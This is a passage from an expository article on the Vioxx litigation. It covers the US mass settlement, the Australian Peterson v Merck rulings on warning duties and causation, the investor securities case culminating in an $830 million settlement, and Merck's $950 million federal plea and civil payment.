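Professional rules forbid restricting a lawyer's right to practise. The agreement states that it is not intended to do so, and it requires lawyers to withdraw only to the extent those rules permit. This protects some clients from losing their lawyers, but it does not address the lawyers' promise to recommend the same settlement to every client.

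Overlawyered (2008), a blog critical of mass litigation, offered a different defence. It accepted that the plaintiffs' lawyers could be called unethical, but argued that the wrong lay in filing thousands of meritless cases. In its view, lawyers who then settled for a small amount were recognising what the cases were worth. The failure of 15,287 claims gives this some support, although a missing pharmacy record does not prove that a case had no merit. The argument also does not apply to a client with a strong case, whose lawyer had to make the same recommendation to every client.

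### Fault, cost and the documents

The settlement did not determine fault. Merck admitted no wrongdoing, and the claimants did not concede that their cases were weak. The settlement included no punitive damages. It did not cover foreign lawsuits or claims by pension funds and state attorneys general, and Merck dealt separately with investors and the federal government.

Analysts considered the settlement a good result for Merck, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck's Novel Vioxx Settlement May Set Standard To Resolve Litigation*. After the Ernst verdict, some forecasts of Merck's total liability had reached tens of billions of dollars. The $4.85 billion was slightly more than Merck's 2006 profit of about $4.4 billion and roughly equal to two years of Vioxx sales, which had reached $2.5 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck's Vioxx tactic pays off*. More than 20 million Americans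 had taken the drug, so the settlement cost Merck about $240 per user.

Parloff also thought Merck had done well, because he considered the facts bad for the company. In his view, it "bent itself into contortions to believe the rosiest possible explanations" of its results. Most juries that had considered Merck's warnings were less critical than he was.

Much of what the public knows about Merck's conduct comes from the lawsuits, which revealed Scolnick's e-mails, the instructions to sales representatives, the July 2000 memorandum listing the three omitted heart attacks, and the April 2001 analysis of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. Berman and other researchers later based their accounts on such documents. The UCSF archive, which anyone can search, holds documents from the Ernst and Humeston cases, the joint case of Cona and McDarby, and a case brought by the widow of Brian Hermans, who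 died at 44.

Fallon said that lawyers had compiled 9 million documents in the litigation. Jurors and reporters see the most revealing ones at trial, and very few Vioxx cases went to trial after November 2007.

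## Peterson v Merck in Australia and the duty to pass on an unproven signal

In Australia, Justice Jessup of the Federal Court heard Graeme Peterson's claim without a jury and gave written reasons. He reached different conclusions on whether Merck had known that Vioxx was dangerous and whether it had kept quiet about a worrying result. A jury's verdict rarely shows whether the jurors believed the first or only the second.

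Peterson had suffered from arthritic back pain for years, and older painkillers upset his stomach. His doctor, John Dickman, first prescribed Vioxx on 10 May 2001. Peterson had a serious heart attack on 8 December 2003. He sued Merck and its subsidiary Merck Sharp & Dohme (Australia), which the court's orders call Merck Australia. He sued for himself and for other Australians who had fallen ill while taking the drug or soon afterwards.

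### What Merck could have known before September 2004

Peterson mainly argued that the companies knew, or should have known, well before his heart attack that Vioxx raised the risk, but Jessup rejected this. In the summary issued with his ruling, *Peterson v Merck Sharpe & Dohme (Aust) Pty Ltd* (Federal Court of Australia, 2010), he accepted that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attack across a population. But he held that Merck could not have been expected to reach that conclusion before September 2004, when the APPROVe trial ended. He was not satisfied that the drug caused strokes, angina or the other conditions in the claim.

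The appeal judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *Merck Sharp & Dohme (Australia) Pty Ltd v Peterson* (2011), quotes his full reasons at length. Jessup gave five reasons why the VIGOR results did not oblige Merck Australia to tell doctors that Vioxx increased cardiovascular risk:

- the results were not consistent across all the conditions in the claim;
- VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen, not with a placebo;
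- its patients took 50 mg a day, twice the maximum recommended dose in Australia;
- such a warning would have gone beyond the prudent scientific consensus of 2000 and 2001;
- it would also have gone beyond what the companies knew or ought to have known.

The last reason depends on his finding about knowledge, but the other four are real limits of the trial. Crikey, an Australian news site, reported that he agreed with a cardiologist who had called VIGOR "hypothesis generating".

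Jessup did not accept the naproxen hypothesis as a full explanation of the heart attacks in VIGOR, because he was not satisfied that naproxen protected the heart strongly enough. But he found that Merck had believed the hypothesis and had reached it by reasoning, so even if the company was wrong, it was not necessarily careless.

His best evidence for the 2004 date was a paper that Garret FitzGerald, the scientist who first proposed the danger, published with his co-authors in September 2004, the month Merck withdrew the drug. They attributed the VIGOR result to a combination of chance and some protective effect of naproxen, and wrote that there was "currently little evidence in humans" that COX-2 drugs promote clots. If FitzGerald could write that, it is hard to say that Merck should already have been sure.

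Outside scientists, however, had less evidence than Merck, which had its own analysis of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials and the unpublished data that later helped to show that the added risk was already significant by April 2002. A single trial settled the matter in September 2004, but that is arguably too late a date for a company with access to all the data.

### A signal that doctors needed to hear about

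Jessup nevertheless held that VIGOR was "a worrisome and important signal of potential cardiovascular risk". All the cardiologists who testified, for either side, agreed. Merck Australia received that signal in March 2000, before it began selling the drug.

A company that knows its drug increases the chance of a heart attack must tell doctors so. If it has only a signal from a trial, it must still tell them what happened in the trial and that the cause is uncertain. That information is true whichever explanation turns out to be right, so doubt about the explanation does not justify withholding it.

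Jessup held that Merck Australia should have given the warning no later than October 2000, when it wrote to doctors about the drug's side effects. It told them that in certain osteoarthritis studies, fewer than 0.1% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, although it also had VIGOR's figure of 0.5%. Jessup accepted that the company might have had legitimate grounds for thinking the higher rate did not apply to these patients, but held that it should have sent doctors the VIGOR result in a form at least as likely to catch their attention as the October letter.

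In January 2001 Merck applied to add the VIGOR results to the product information, Australia's equivalent of the label. The regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, approved the change on 16 November 2001. The new paragraph, under "Precautions", included the difference in clotting events, the dose, the comparison with naproxen and the lack of a difference in other studies. It told doctors to assess the importance of the data for patients at risk of clots.

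Jessup considered this text a reasonable warning. It gave the rate for all clotting events but not for heart attacks. He excused the omission because he took the heart attack figure of 0.5% to be part of the overall figure of 1.67%, but the first is a percentage of patients and the second is a rate per 100 patient-years. The combined figure also made the signal look weaker, because the relative risk was much higher for heart attacks than for all clotting events.

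Jessup objected to how Merck Australia delivered the warning. Dickman testified that he would not know about a change to a drug's product information unless somebody notified him. Jessup held that reasonable care required Merck Australia to send doctors a letter as well as amend the text.

Merck was able to write to doctors. On 28 August and 3 October 2001 it had sent them letters disputing the paper by the cardiologists Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol. In August it wrote that the difference in heart attacks "can be explained by" naproxen, and in October it called this "an explanation". The FDA had sent Merck a warning letter about the naproxen claim on 17 September, but it is unclear whether that is why Merck softened its wording.

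Merck Australia also argued that complying with the regulator was all the law required. Jessup rejected this, and the appeal judges agreed with him. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Act did not regulate what a company told doctors in its own letters. A company could also comply with the rules and still be careless, just as a motorist can obey the traffic rules and still drive carelessly. The ten months the regulator took to approve the new text therefore did not excuse the company's silence in the meantime.

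### Why Peterson lost in negligence

Peterson still lost his negligence claim, because Jessup found that a proper warning would not have stopped him from taking the drug. The judge considered what would have happened if Dickman had received a letter with the November 2001 wording before he first prescribed Vioxx to Peterson. Dickman's experience with the drug had been very positive. He considered Peterson's heart risk mild to moderate, and 1.67 clotting events per 100 patient-years seemed low to him. Jessup thought Dickman would have emphasised the benefits and left the decision to Peterson, who respected his advice and had a long history of stomach trouble on other painkillers.

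Peterson testified that he would have refused a drug that roughly doubled his risk of a heart attack. But on Jessup's findings, nobody could have told him in 2001 that Vioxx did so. His lawyer also asked how he would have reacted if told that the risk was two, three or four times as high as on naproxen. Peterson said he would have wanted to know where the figures came from, and declined to speculate further.

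A duty to pass on a signal has a serious weakness. The milder the required warning, the less likely it is to have changed a prescription, so a patient can prove that the company should have given the warning and still recover no damages. In McDarby's case, the trial judge had told jurors to presume that the doctor would have heeded an adequate warning. Jessup made no such presumption and worked out what Dickman would have done.

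The claim for misleading conduct, under section 52 of the Trade Practices Act 1974, failed for a similar reason. Jessup held that Merck Australia's silence about VIGOR was misleading until 16 November 2001, when accurate product information became available. After that, the company could be careless in not writing to doctors without misleading them. "It is quite possible to refrain from warning without misleading," he wrote. (An early paragraph of the appeal judgment suggests that he found no misleading marketing at all, but his summary and orders show otherwise.)

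Jessup also criticised the company's sales representatives for emphasising the drug's safety to Dickman. But Dickman testified that he would not take a representative's word about safety, and Jessup found that Dickman would have prescribed Vioxx without their assurances.

### Defective, but protected by the state-of-the-art defence

Under section 75AD of the same Act, a manufacturer had to compensate people injured by its defective goods even if it had not been negligent. Goods were defective if they were less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". Jessup did not think the public expects drugs to have no side effects, but he thought it can expect the company to give doctors enough information, including about side effects that are only suspected, to make a cautious judgment. He held that Vioxx was defective because it carried a risk of heart attack that the company had not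 adequately communicated.

The state-of-the-art defence nevertheless protected Merck Australia. It applied if scientific or technical knowledge at the time of supply could not have revealed the defect. Jessup held that scientists established the higher risk only in September 2004, nine months after Peterson's heart attack. Because Merck was at the forefront of research on its own molecule, he treated the company's knowledge as the state of scientific knowledge.

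Jessup found that the missing information had helped make Vioxx defective, but when he turned to the defence he considered only the risk in the drug itself. Merck Australia could easily have discovered that it had not told doctors about VIGOR. Jessup recognised and accepted that, on his approach, a company could suspect a risk strongly enough to owe a warning and still rely on the defence.

On appeal, Peterson argued that a company has discovered a defect once it knows there is a real and serious risk that the defect exists. The Full Court of three judges disagreed. They held that the state of knowledge included the conclusions scientists could draw from VIGOR as well as its numbers, and those conclusions were uncertain. They agreed with Jessup on the defect and the defence.

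The Act can also be read another way. Its test is whether knowledge was "such as to enable that defect to be discovered", and in 2000 scientists already knew how to run a placebo-controlled trial, although they did not yet have a finished one. Jessup rightly noted that giving people in arthritic pain a placebo for a long period would have been unethical. APPROVe avoided this problem by enrolling people with a history of bowel polyps, and Scolnick's proposed trial comparing Vioxx with Tylenol would have avoided it too.

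Jessup found that Merck's research had been reasonable. But if the defence depends on what the company has established, a company prolongs its own protection by postponing the decisive trial. The duty to do reasonable research has to prevent this, and Peterson could not prove that Merck had breached that duty.

### The award and the appeal

Peterson won his award on two other claims under the Trade Practices Act, neither of which required proof that the company knew of the danger. Section 74B covered goods unfit for the purpose the buyer had made known, and section 74D covered goods that were not of merchantable quality. Jessup held that a drug that about doubled the risk of heart attack was not reasonably fit for relieving arthritic pain. He awarded Peterson A$330,465.35 on these claims, although the company could not have known of the danger. Peterson received no damages for the company's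 failure to disclose the signal it did have.

Merck (2010) announced that it would appeal against the "limited portions" of the findings that went against its subsidiary, and stressed that the court had dismissed every claim against the parent company. The Full Court allowed the subsidiary's appeal on 12 October 2011.

| Issue | Jessup, 2010 | Full Court, 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did Vioxx contribute to the heart attack? | Yes | Not proved |
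| Warning of a known risk | Not required before September 2004 | Finding stands |
| Passing on the VIGOR signal | Required, and a letter to doctors was necessary | Finding about the letter reversed in Peterson's case |
| Misleading conduct | Until 16 November 2001, but it did not affect the prescription | Finding stands |
| Defective goods | Defective, but the state-of-the-art defence applies | Upheld on both points |
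| Fitness for purpose and merchantable quality | For Peterson | Reversed |

The judges rejected the fitness claim partly because they defined Peterson's purpose as relief from arthritic pain without stomach trouble. In their view, he had implicitly told the pharmacist this by filling the prescription, but he had not implicitly added that the drug must not materially raise his risk of a life-threatening condition. This is a narrow view of what a patient expects, since few people would think to state that requirement.

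Their other, stronger objection was that a relative risk of 2 cannot by itself show that a medicine is unfit, because the importance of a doubling depends on the original risk and on the drug's benefits. In APPROVe, patients on Vioxx had 0.69 heart attacks per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.27 on placebo. That is about one extra heart attack for every 240 people treated for a year. Some patients with severe stomach problems might reasonably accept that risk, provided they are told about it.

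The reversal on the letter to doctors is less convincing. The Full Court decided that Dickman had learned of the November 2001 change, because he agreed in cross-examination that updated drug guides, colleagues and sales representatives could alert him to such changes. But he had agreed only that these sources existed. He also said that his prescribing software did not show which drugs had changed, and Jessup had found that he did not read the new paragraph.

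The judges also cited three letters as evidence that Merck Australia had tried to inform doctors. In two of them, the company disputed the cardiologists' paper and argued that naproxen explained the heart attacks. In the passage the judges quoted from the third, sent in March 2002, it praised VIGOR's results for the stomach. A company can hardly satisfy a duty to pass on a warning sign by sending arguments against it. The judges did confine this ruling to Peterson's circumstances, and left open whether other patients' doctors had received enough information.

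### Why a doubled risk did not prove causation

Jessup had found that Vioxx made "some material contribution" to the clot that caused Peterson's heart attack. But he could not find that Peterson would have avoided the heart attack without the drug, because "there is no way of knowing". His finding also depended on Peterson having taken Vioxx almost daily in the preceding weeks, which Peterson had done by using pills from his wife's prescription.

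The admission that nobody could know defeated Peterson's claim in the Full Court. Under Australian law, he had to show that he would probably not have had the heart attack without Vioxx, and showing that the drug increased his risk was not enough. The Conversation's *Vioxx withdrawal* singled out this principle as important well beyond cases about medicines.

Courts elsewhere have relaxed the rule. In Britain, people with mesothelioma can win by showing that a defendant's asbestos materially increased their risk. Canadian courts have made exceptions where scientific limits make ordinary proof impossible. The Full Court said that only Australia's High Court could make such a change. The British exception would probably not have helped Peterson, because judges confined it to diseases with a single causative agent, and heart attacks have many causes.

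Unlike Texas, Australia does not require a relative risk above 2. Statistical studies are one strand in a "cable" of evidence, and the judge has to be persuaded by the whole. Peterson relied mainly on two kinds of evidence. His experts put his relative risk at about 2, which implies a probability of roughly 50% that Vioxx caused his heart attack. FitzGerald's hypothesis supplied a possible mechanism, but Jessup had found it plausible but unproven, partly because nobody had shown that COX-2 was present in the lining of the arteries.

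The Full Court thought that Peterson's health weakened the statistical part of his case. He was overweight, had high blood pressure, high cholesterol and a thickened heart muscle, and used to smoke. The cardiologists expected about a quarter of such people to have a heart attack within five years even without Vioxx. The judges wrote that Peterson "may simply have been the unlucky one in four".

Whether this reasoning works depends on how Vioxx raises risk. If it doubles everyone's risk, Peterson's other risk factors do not change the share of heart attacks it causes. If it instead adds the same amount to everyone's risk, that share is much smaller for people already at high risk. A one in four chance over five years is roughly six heart attacks per 100 people a year. Adding the 0.42 from APPROVe would make Vioxx responsible for only about 7% of them. The judges did not say which they assumed.

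They also wrote that a very low risk may remain so low after doubling that blaming the drug would offend common sense. This reasoning is wrong once the injury has happened. If a drug raises the risk of a disease from one in a million to ten in a million, it probably caused any given case among its users, however unlikely the disease was beforehand.

Jessup accepted that Vioxx does not cause plaque to build up or rupture. On FitzGerald's theory, the drug makes a clot more likely after a rupture, so Peterson's diseased arteries would act together with Vioxx rather than simply being a rival explanation for his heart attack. The Full Court suggested that patients whose heart attacks had no other likely cause might still win, but on this theory patients with healthy arteries are the least likely to have a heart attack from Vioxx.

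The result is easier to defend than the reasoning. A relative risk of "about 2" means the odds that Vioxx caused Peterson's heart attack were roughly even, and he needed to show better odds than that. His best figure was the relative risk of 2.53 for heart attacks in APPROVe, equivalent to a probability of about 60% that the drug was the cause, but in their joint report neither of his own cardiologists put his personal risk that high.

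### The High Court and the class settlement

On 11 May 2012, the High Court of Australia refused Peterson permission to appeal and ordered him to pay costs (High Court of Australia, 2012). Chief Justice French said only that the applications were "not suitable vehicles" for the questions of principle, according to Mondaq's *Product Liability* (2012). The refusal ended Peterson's own claim, but the High Court did not endorse the Full Court's reasoning about risk.

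Another 1,660 people had registered claims as members of the class. The Full Court had left in place Jessup's answers to the questions common to the class, including his finding that Merck Australia had failed to tell health professionals generally about the signal. The parties nevertheless agreed to settle for A$2,000 for each eligible survivor and A$1,500 for each death, with caps that could reduce both amounts. As in the American programme, claimants needed medical records of a heart attack and evidence of a recent supply of Vioxx.

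Jessup refused to approve the settlement in the Federal Court of Australia's *Peterson v Merck Sharp & Dohme (Aust) Pty Ltd (No 6)* (2013). Peterson had lost because of his other risk factors, yet the settlement paid the same amount to people with and without such factors. This was a windfall for people in Peterson's position and an "obvious injustice" to those with strong claims.

The parties came back with a points system that took risk factors into account. The total was A$497,500, and the most anyone could receive was A$4,629.36. Jessup approved the scheme in the Federal Court of Australia's *Peterson v Merck Sharp & Dohme (Aust) Pty Ltd (No 7)* (2015), though he found it "inconceivable" that an independently advised person would consider that adequate compensation for a heart attack caused by Vioxx.

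He also described how the settlement had probably come about. Peterson owed Merck legal costs that would have ruined him, and Merck would waive them if the case settled. He thought the temptation to compromise other people's claims must have been "irresistible", and that the settlement had "a certain whiff of expediency about it". Jessup approved it because the class members knew the terms and few had objected, none had offered to take over as lead claimant, and they would otherwise probably get nothing. By comparison, the average American payment for a heart attack was US$186,825.

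### Two judgments of Merck's good faith

Jessup took a much more favourable view of Merck than Judge Payne did in *McDarby*, where Payne held that a jury could find that Merck had manipulated the regulatory process for money. Jessup rejected the accusation that the company had turned a "blind eye" to VIGOR and found that it had not unreasonably withheld data about heart risks.

Much of the contrast comes from procedure. Jessup weighed the evidence from both sides and decided what he believed, whereas Payne described the facts as McDarby's jury could have seen them. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because a jury could reasonably distrust Merck even if a judge at a different trial did not. The Australian appeal did not test Jessup's view, because Peterson's lawyers attacked Merck's good faith but did not challenge the finding that Merck had reached a reasoned conclusion about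 naproxen.

The evidence also differed. Payne's account relies heavily on Merck's argument with the FDA over the American label, whereas Peterson's case depended on what an Australian subsidiary told an Australian doctor. However, according to Faunce, Townsend and McEwan in *The Vioxx pharmaceutical scandal*, Jessup did hear about misleading practices that the company used to promote the drug.

Merck's beliefs mattered more in Australia because the legal tests differed. The American labelling rule required only reasonable evidence of an association, so Merck's own view of the cause mattered little. Peterson had pleaded that the companies knew or should have known of an actual increase in risk, which made the quality of their reasoning central. Jessup's secondary finding, about the signal, is much closer to the American rule. The two courts nearly agree on that point, since both treated March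 2000 as the month when Merck had information doctors needed.

Jessup and Payne had a more genuine disagreement about the warning itself. Jessup accepted a paragraph under Precautions that described the trial and left doctors to judge its importance. A New Jersey jury found similar information under the same heading inadequate, and Payne upheld the verdict, partly because Merck had fought to keep that information out of the Warnings section.

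## Investors and prosecutors on what Merck said about safety

Graeme Peterson lost his case in Australia because nobody could tell whether he would have had his heart attack without Vioxx. Investors who sued Merck did not have to prove that the drug had caused anyone's heart attack. They claimed that they had paid too much for their shares because Merck had misdescribed the drug, and that they lost money when the share price fell. Merck's shares fell by more than $12 on 30 September 2004, the day it withdrew Vioxx.

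American investors who sue for fraud usually rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Judge Stanley Chesler of the federal court in New Jersey handled their case against Merck. As Chesler (2015), in *In re Merck & Co., Inc. Securities, Derivative & "ERISA" Litigation*, set out the law, they had to prove:

1. a false or misleading statement, or an omission, about something important to investors;
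2. scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or recklessness;
3. a connection with buying or selling shares;
4. reliance on the statement;
5. a financial loss;
6. a causal link between the statement and the loss.

Causation was still an issue in the investors' case, but it concerned their financial losses. Their expert, David Tabak, estimated how much lower Merck's share price would have been if the company had told the truth, which depended on how many Vioxx sales it would then have lost. Merck objected that his estimates assumed it would have had to withdraw the drug or add a ruinous warning. A jury could settle that dispute by considering how doctors and markets would have reacted, without deciding whose heart attack Vioxx had caused.

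Chesler wrote that the only question in the case was whether Merck and its scientists had deliberately or recklessly deceived investors in their public remarks on Vioxx. He thought both sides had lost sight of this, and wrote that the case was not about whether the drug was a good medicine or whether Merck had tested it properly.

Despite this advantage, investors had to prove more than patients did about what Merck knew. A patient could win by showing that Merck should have known of a risk, but an investor had to show that the speakers knew they were misleading people, or that the danger of misleading them was too obvious for the speakers to have missed.

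### Why the FDA's letter did not start the clock

The first investors sued on 6 November 2003. Federal law gave them two years from "the discovery of the facts constituting the violation", and no more than five years from the violation. They were therefore too late if they had discovered those facts, or should have, before 6 November 2001.

By then Merck had announced the VIGOR results, and the FDA had posted its September 2001 warning letter about the naproxen claim on its website. Patients had filed lawsuits accusing Merck of concealing the danger. On 9 October *The New York Times* quoted Edward Scolnick, Merck's research chief, as saying that either naproxen lowered the heart attack rate or Vioxx raised it. In 2007 Judge Chesler dismissed the investors' case as filed too late, ruling that this public information had put them on "inquiry notice", meaning that it should have prompted a reasonable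 investor to investigate.

A divided appeals court revived the case in 2008. McMahon and Scott (2010), in *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. v. Richard Reynolds et al*, an account sympathetic to the drug industry, say the judges disagreed about what the false statement was. Chesler thought it was the claim that Vioxx was safer than it was, which the FDA's letter called into question. The appeals judges thought it was Merck's claim to believe the naproxen hypothesis. On that view, the letter did not reveal the false statement, because the FDA had called the hypothesis unproven without suggesting that Merck disbelieved it.

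The second idea, which McMahon and Scott find artificial, fits the facts better than they allow. Outsiders could argue about naproxen for years using published studies, but only people at Merck knew whether they believed what they were saying about it.

Judge Roth dissented. She thought investors needed to know only the general outline of a fraud, and that the FDA had supplied it by reprimanding Merck for promoting one explanation that the company knew was unproven. The majority also relied on the share price, which fell 6.6% in the days after the FDA's letter appeared online but had recovered by 1 October. They took the recovery as a sign that the market had not seen evidence of fraud. The recovery could equally mean that investors expected doctors to keep prescribing the drug.

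Merck appealed to the US Supreme Court. To show that the suit came too late, the company had to argue that the public had good reason to suspect it of fraud in 2001, even though it denied committing any.

The Supreme Court ruled for the investors on 27 April 2010, with no justice dissenting from the result. *U.S. Supreme Court Allows Merck Vioxx Securities Suit to Proceed* (2010), a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about investor lawsuits, describes the ruling as a surprise because the Court had recently favoured companies in a series of securities cases.

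*The Supreme Court Rejects "Inquiry Notice" as Trigger to Start Running* (2010), by the law firm Simpson Thacher, explains Justice Breyer's reasoning. The limitations period starts when investors discover the facts that make up the violation or when reasonably diligent investors would have done so, whichever comes first. Those facts include scienter, because there is no fraud without it, so having a reason to investigate is not enough to start the period.

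Merck had argued that a seriously false statement normally suggests scienter by itself. Breyer answered that a company's incorrect earnings prediction, for example, does not by itself show whether the company lied or made an honest mistake.

He also had a practical reason. Since 1995, a federal statute has required judges to dismiss investors' complaints that lack specific facts supporting a "strong inference" of scienter. If the two years could run out before those facts came to light, a company could escape liability by hiding its intentions until the deadline passed.

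The FDA's letter did not meet this test because it left both explanations open. According to the law firm Gordon Rees in *U.S. Supreme Court Holds That the Time for Filing a Securities Fraud Lawsuit Does Not Begin Running*, the Court noted that the FDA itself had called the naproxen hypothesis a "possible explanation" and had faulted Merck for not publicising the other one. The letter gave no way to tell whether Merck had left out the other explanation to deceive people or because it sincerely thought that explanation was wrong. The patients' lawsuits contained only general accusations about Merck's state of mind.

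This reasoning helped the investors with the deadline but could have hurt them later. At the hearing, Justice Kennedy told their lawyer that the FDA had made clear the hypothesis was only a hypothesis, so it might be hard to claim that Merck had hidden this. In *What Does Merck & Co. v. Reynolds Mean for the Future* (2010), WilmerHale, another law firm, saw some comfort for companies, because if a regulator's warning letter and product liability lawsuits reveal nothing about scienter, investors cannot build a fraud complaint on them alone.

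Investors suing for securities fraud need evidence of what people inside the company thought, and most of that evidence is in the company's files. This makes the five-year limit on such claims important, because it runs from the violation regardless of what investors know. If a company's doubts stay private for that long, investors can no longer bring this kind of claim, even if its e-mails become public in the sixth year.

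### When a sincere opinion can mislead

The Supreme Court had decided only that the investors had sued in time. In 2014 Merck, Scolnick and Alise Reicin, who had helped design VIGOR, asked Chesler to end the case without a trial, arguing that no reasonable jury could find scienter. He ruled in May 2015, treating the periods before and after Merck announced the VIGOR results separately.

Merck made four of the disputed statements before 27 March 2000. One was a May 1999 press release that listed the most common side effects of Vioxx as respiratory infection, diarrhoea and nausea. The investors argued that Merck was reckless to vouch for the drug's safety without first testing Garret FitzGerald's hypothesis about clots. They did not claim that Merck knew at the time that the drug caused heart attacks.

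The investors cited Judge Chesler's own 2005 decision about Vanlev, a blood pressure drug that Bristol-Myers Squibb was developing. Bristol-Myers had listed common side effects without mentioning angioedema, a dangerous swelling it had seen in its trials. In one trial, African-American women on Vanlev had more than ten times as many cases as those on the comparison drug. Merck, by contrast, had only urine measurements and a theory about what they might mean.

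The closest thing to clinical evidence was a February 1998 analysis by Merck researcher Douglas Watson. He compared patients in the Vioxx trials with placebo patients from trials of two other Merck drugs, and found that women in the Vioxx trials had more than twice the rate of cardiovascular events. Because most of the Vioxx trials were still blinded, his figure combined women on Vioxx with women on placebo and other painkillers, and could not show that Vioxx was responsible.

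Chesler dismissed the claims about all four statements. He wrote that securities law regulates what a company says, and that suing a company for doing too little research would extend that law into matters that belong to the FDA. Under the Texas doubling rule, a company had little to fear from a trial it never ran. This ruling has a similar effect, because a company that has not looked for a danger has fewer internal results that could contradict its public statements.

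The other 29 statements came after VIGOR, and many of them expressed Merck's support for the naproxen hypothesis. Such opinions are harder to call false than statements of fact. If Scolnick said that naproxen was the most likely explanation and believed it, he had described his own view correctly.

Two months before Chesler ruled, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a sincere opinion can never mislead investors. The defendant in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* had told investors that it believed it was complying with the law. The Court reasoned that people who hear a company's opinion reasonably assume it has some basis. A company that says it believes its product is safe, but leaves out that it has never checked, can therefore mislead them even if it is sincere. The opinion has to "fairly align" with the information the company holds.

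*Omnicare* concerned a different part of securities law that does not require scienter (intent or recklessness), so Chesler used it only as a guide. Under the rule he applied, an opinion could be fraudulent if the speaker did not hold it or had no reasonable basis for it. The investors still had to prove scienter. If Scolnick and Reicin sincerely believed what they said, this meant showing that they knew, or must have known, that their grounds were much weaker than they implied.

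(The four early statements did not raise this issue, because Merck had made them as plain assertions about Vioxx and not as opinions.)

The drafts of the March 2000 press release are perhaps the best evidence against Merck. In an early draft, the company wrote that it was "unclear" whether the results reflected harm from Vioxx or protection from naproxen. In a later draft, it wrote "we believe" naproxen was the reason. In the final version, it did not mention that Vioxx might be harmful and called the results "consistent with" naproxen's effect on platelets. This description was literally true, but the results were also consistent with Vioxx causing clots.

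The revised press release omitted a correct statement of uncertainty, and Merck had little new evidence to justify removing it. Its scientists had found a small study of a different painkiller and a paper in which naproxen had no significant effect on heart attacks. Press releases go through many drafts, so the change in wording does not prove bad faith.

Merck's consultants then told it that the explanation was inadequate. On 28 March 2000, the day after the announcement, Scolnick and Reicin received comments from one consultant, Patrono, who thought the difference was too large to be plausible even if the comparison drug had been aspirin. At a meeting that October, FitzGerald said the effect was twice what he would expect if naproxen worked like aspirin. John Oates, who had chaired Merck's outside scientific advisers, thought that naproxen might be protecting patients while Vioxx harmed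 them.

Six weeks later Scolnick told Merck's annual business briefing that the cardiovascular results were "unambiguously related" to fewer events on naproxen. By the end of January he had written to Merck's chief executive that nobody could prove this. The investors could not sue over the December remark because they had not included it in their complaint, but Chesler accepted it as evidence of what Scolnick was thinking when he made other statements.

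The evidence about Reicin concerned how she presented data. Colleagues and outside advisers had warned her that the VIGOR article's claim about the 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin had no valid statistical basis. She also changed how Merck counted deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. Raymond Bain, who ran Merck's biostatistics department, told her that the planned method preserved more of the randomised comparison. He added that the doubling of deaths estimated even by her method "requires evaluation".

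Merck replied that Scolnick and Reicin had first suspected Vioxx, but sincerely changed their minds after reviewing the company's other trials and finding no excess of heart attacks. It also gave scientific reasons for the choice of counting method. The appeals court had previously ruled that a later disagreement about science is not fraud, but that misrepresenting data in bad faith can be. Chesler found Merck's arguments plausible and the evidence "in a word, mixed", and he left the decision to a jury.

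Chesler rejected one of the investors' claims about this period. In December 2001 Scolnick told Bloomberg News that Merck would do more research to be "100 percent sure" that Vioxx was safe, and would report the answer whatever it was. On the same day Merck told about 300 securities analysts that it would run a large trial of heart outcomes. Merck cancelled that trial, called VALOR, in March 2002, but Chesler held that the cancellation did not make Scolnick's words misleading.

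### The $830 million settlement

An insider trading claim against Scolnick also survived. On 25 October 2000, a month before the VIGOR article appeared, he sold 800,600 Merck shares at $85 each, for about $68 million. Mississippi's public pension fund bought shares the same day. Chesler did not decide whether the sale was suspicious.

No jury considered these questions, because Merck settled with the investors before the trial set for 1 March 2016. It agreed to pay them $830 million, plus up to $232 million for their lawyers' fees and expenses, according to *In re Merck & Co., Inc. Securities Litigation (Vioxx-Related)*, a page by Bernstein Litowitz, one of the firms that represented the investors. The court gave the settlement final approval on 28 June 2016, more than twelve years after the first investor sued.

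According to Bernstein Litowitz, Merck's market value fell by tens of billions of dollars after the withdrawal. If it fell by $20 billion, the investors recovered about 4% of the loss. Much of the fall would have happened even if Merck had been frank from the start, because the company had lost a best-selling drug and faced thousands of lawsuits from patients. The 4% figure therefore does not show that the settlement was too small.

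McMahon and Scott considered the whole case flimsy. They pointed out that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices securities fraud, had closed its Vioxx investigation in 2009 without charging anyone. But an agency may decline to bring a case for many reasons, and Chesler, who later examined the evidence in detail, thought a reasonable jury could find fraud.

### The guilty plea and the civil payment

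Federal prosecutors finished their own investigation in November 2011. Merck agreed to pay $950 million, as the department announced in U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*. The total is easy to mistake for a penalty for hiding heart attacks, but the criminal part had nothing to do with them:

| Part | Amount | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
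| Criminal fine | $321,636,000 | Promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use |
| Civil payment to the federal government | $426,389,000 | Alleged misleading statements about heart safety, and the same unapproved promotion |
| Civil payment to state Medicaid programmes | $201,975,000 | As above, including alleged false statements to state agencies |

Merck pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, selling a misbranded drug. It had promoted Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis for nearly three years before the FDA approved that use in April 2002. The U.S. Department of Justice later announced that Judge Patti Saris in Boston had imposed the agreed fine.

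This was a much simpler charge for prosecutors than lying about heart risks, and it did not depend on whether Vioxx was safe for the heart. They had the approval date and evidence of what Merck's representatives were promoting. A misdemeanour of this kind does not require proof of intent, so prosecutors did not have to establish what Scolnick believed about naproxen.

However, the offence was somewhat related to the danger. The patients in VIGOR had rheumatoid arthritis, so Merck was promoting the drug to the same group in which its own trial had found more heart attacks.

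The civil settlement covered claims that Merck's misleading statements about heart safety had led public health programmes to pay for prescriptions. Like the investors, the government was trying to recover money it had spent, and it did not need to identify anyone the drug had injured. The Justice Department did not say how much of the $628 million was for those statements and how much was for unapproved promotion.

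These remained allegations. Merck's general counsel, Bruce Kuhlik, said the company had acted "responsibly and in good faith", including in its activities concerning the drug's safety profile, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Merck & Co. to pay $950M to settle Vioxx probe*. Merck also accepted a monitoring agreement that requires its top officials to certify its compliance each year and the company to publish information about its payments to doctors.

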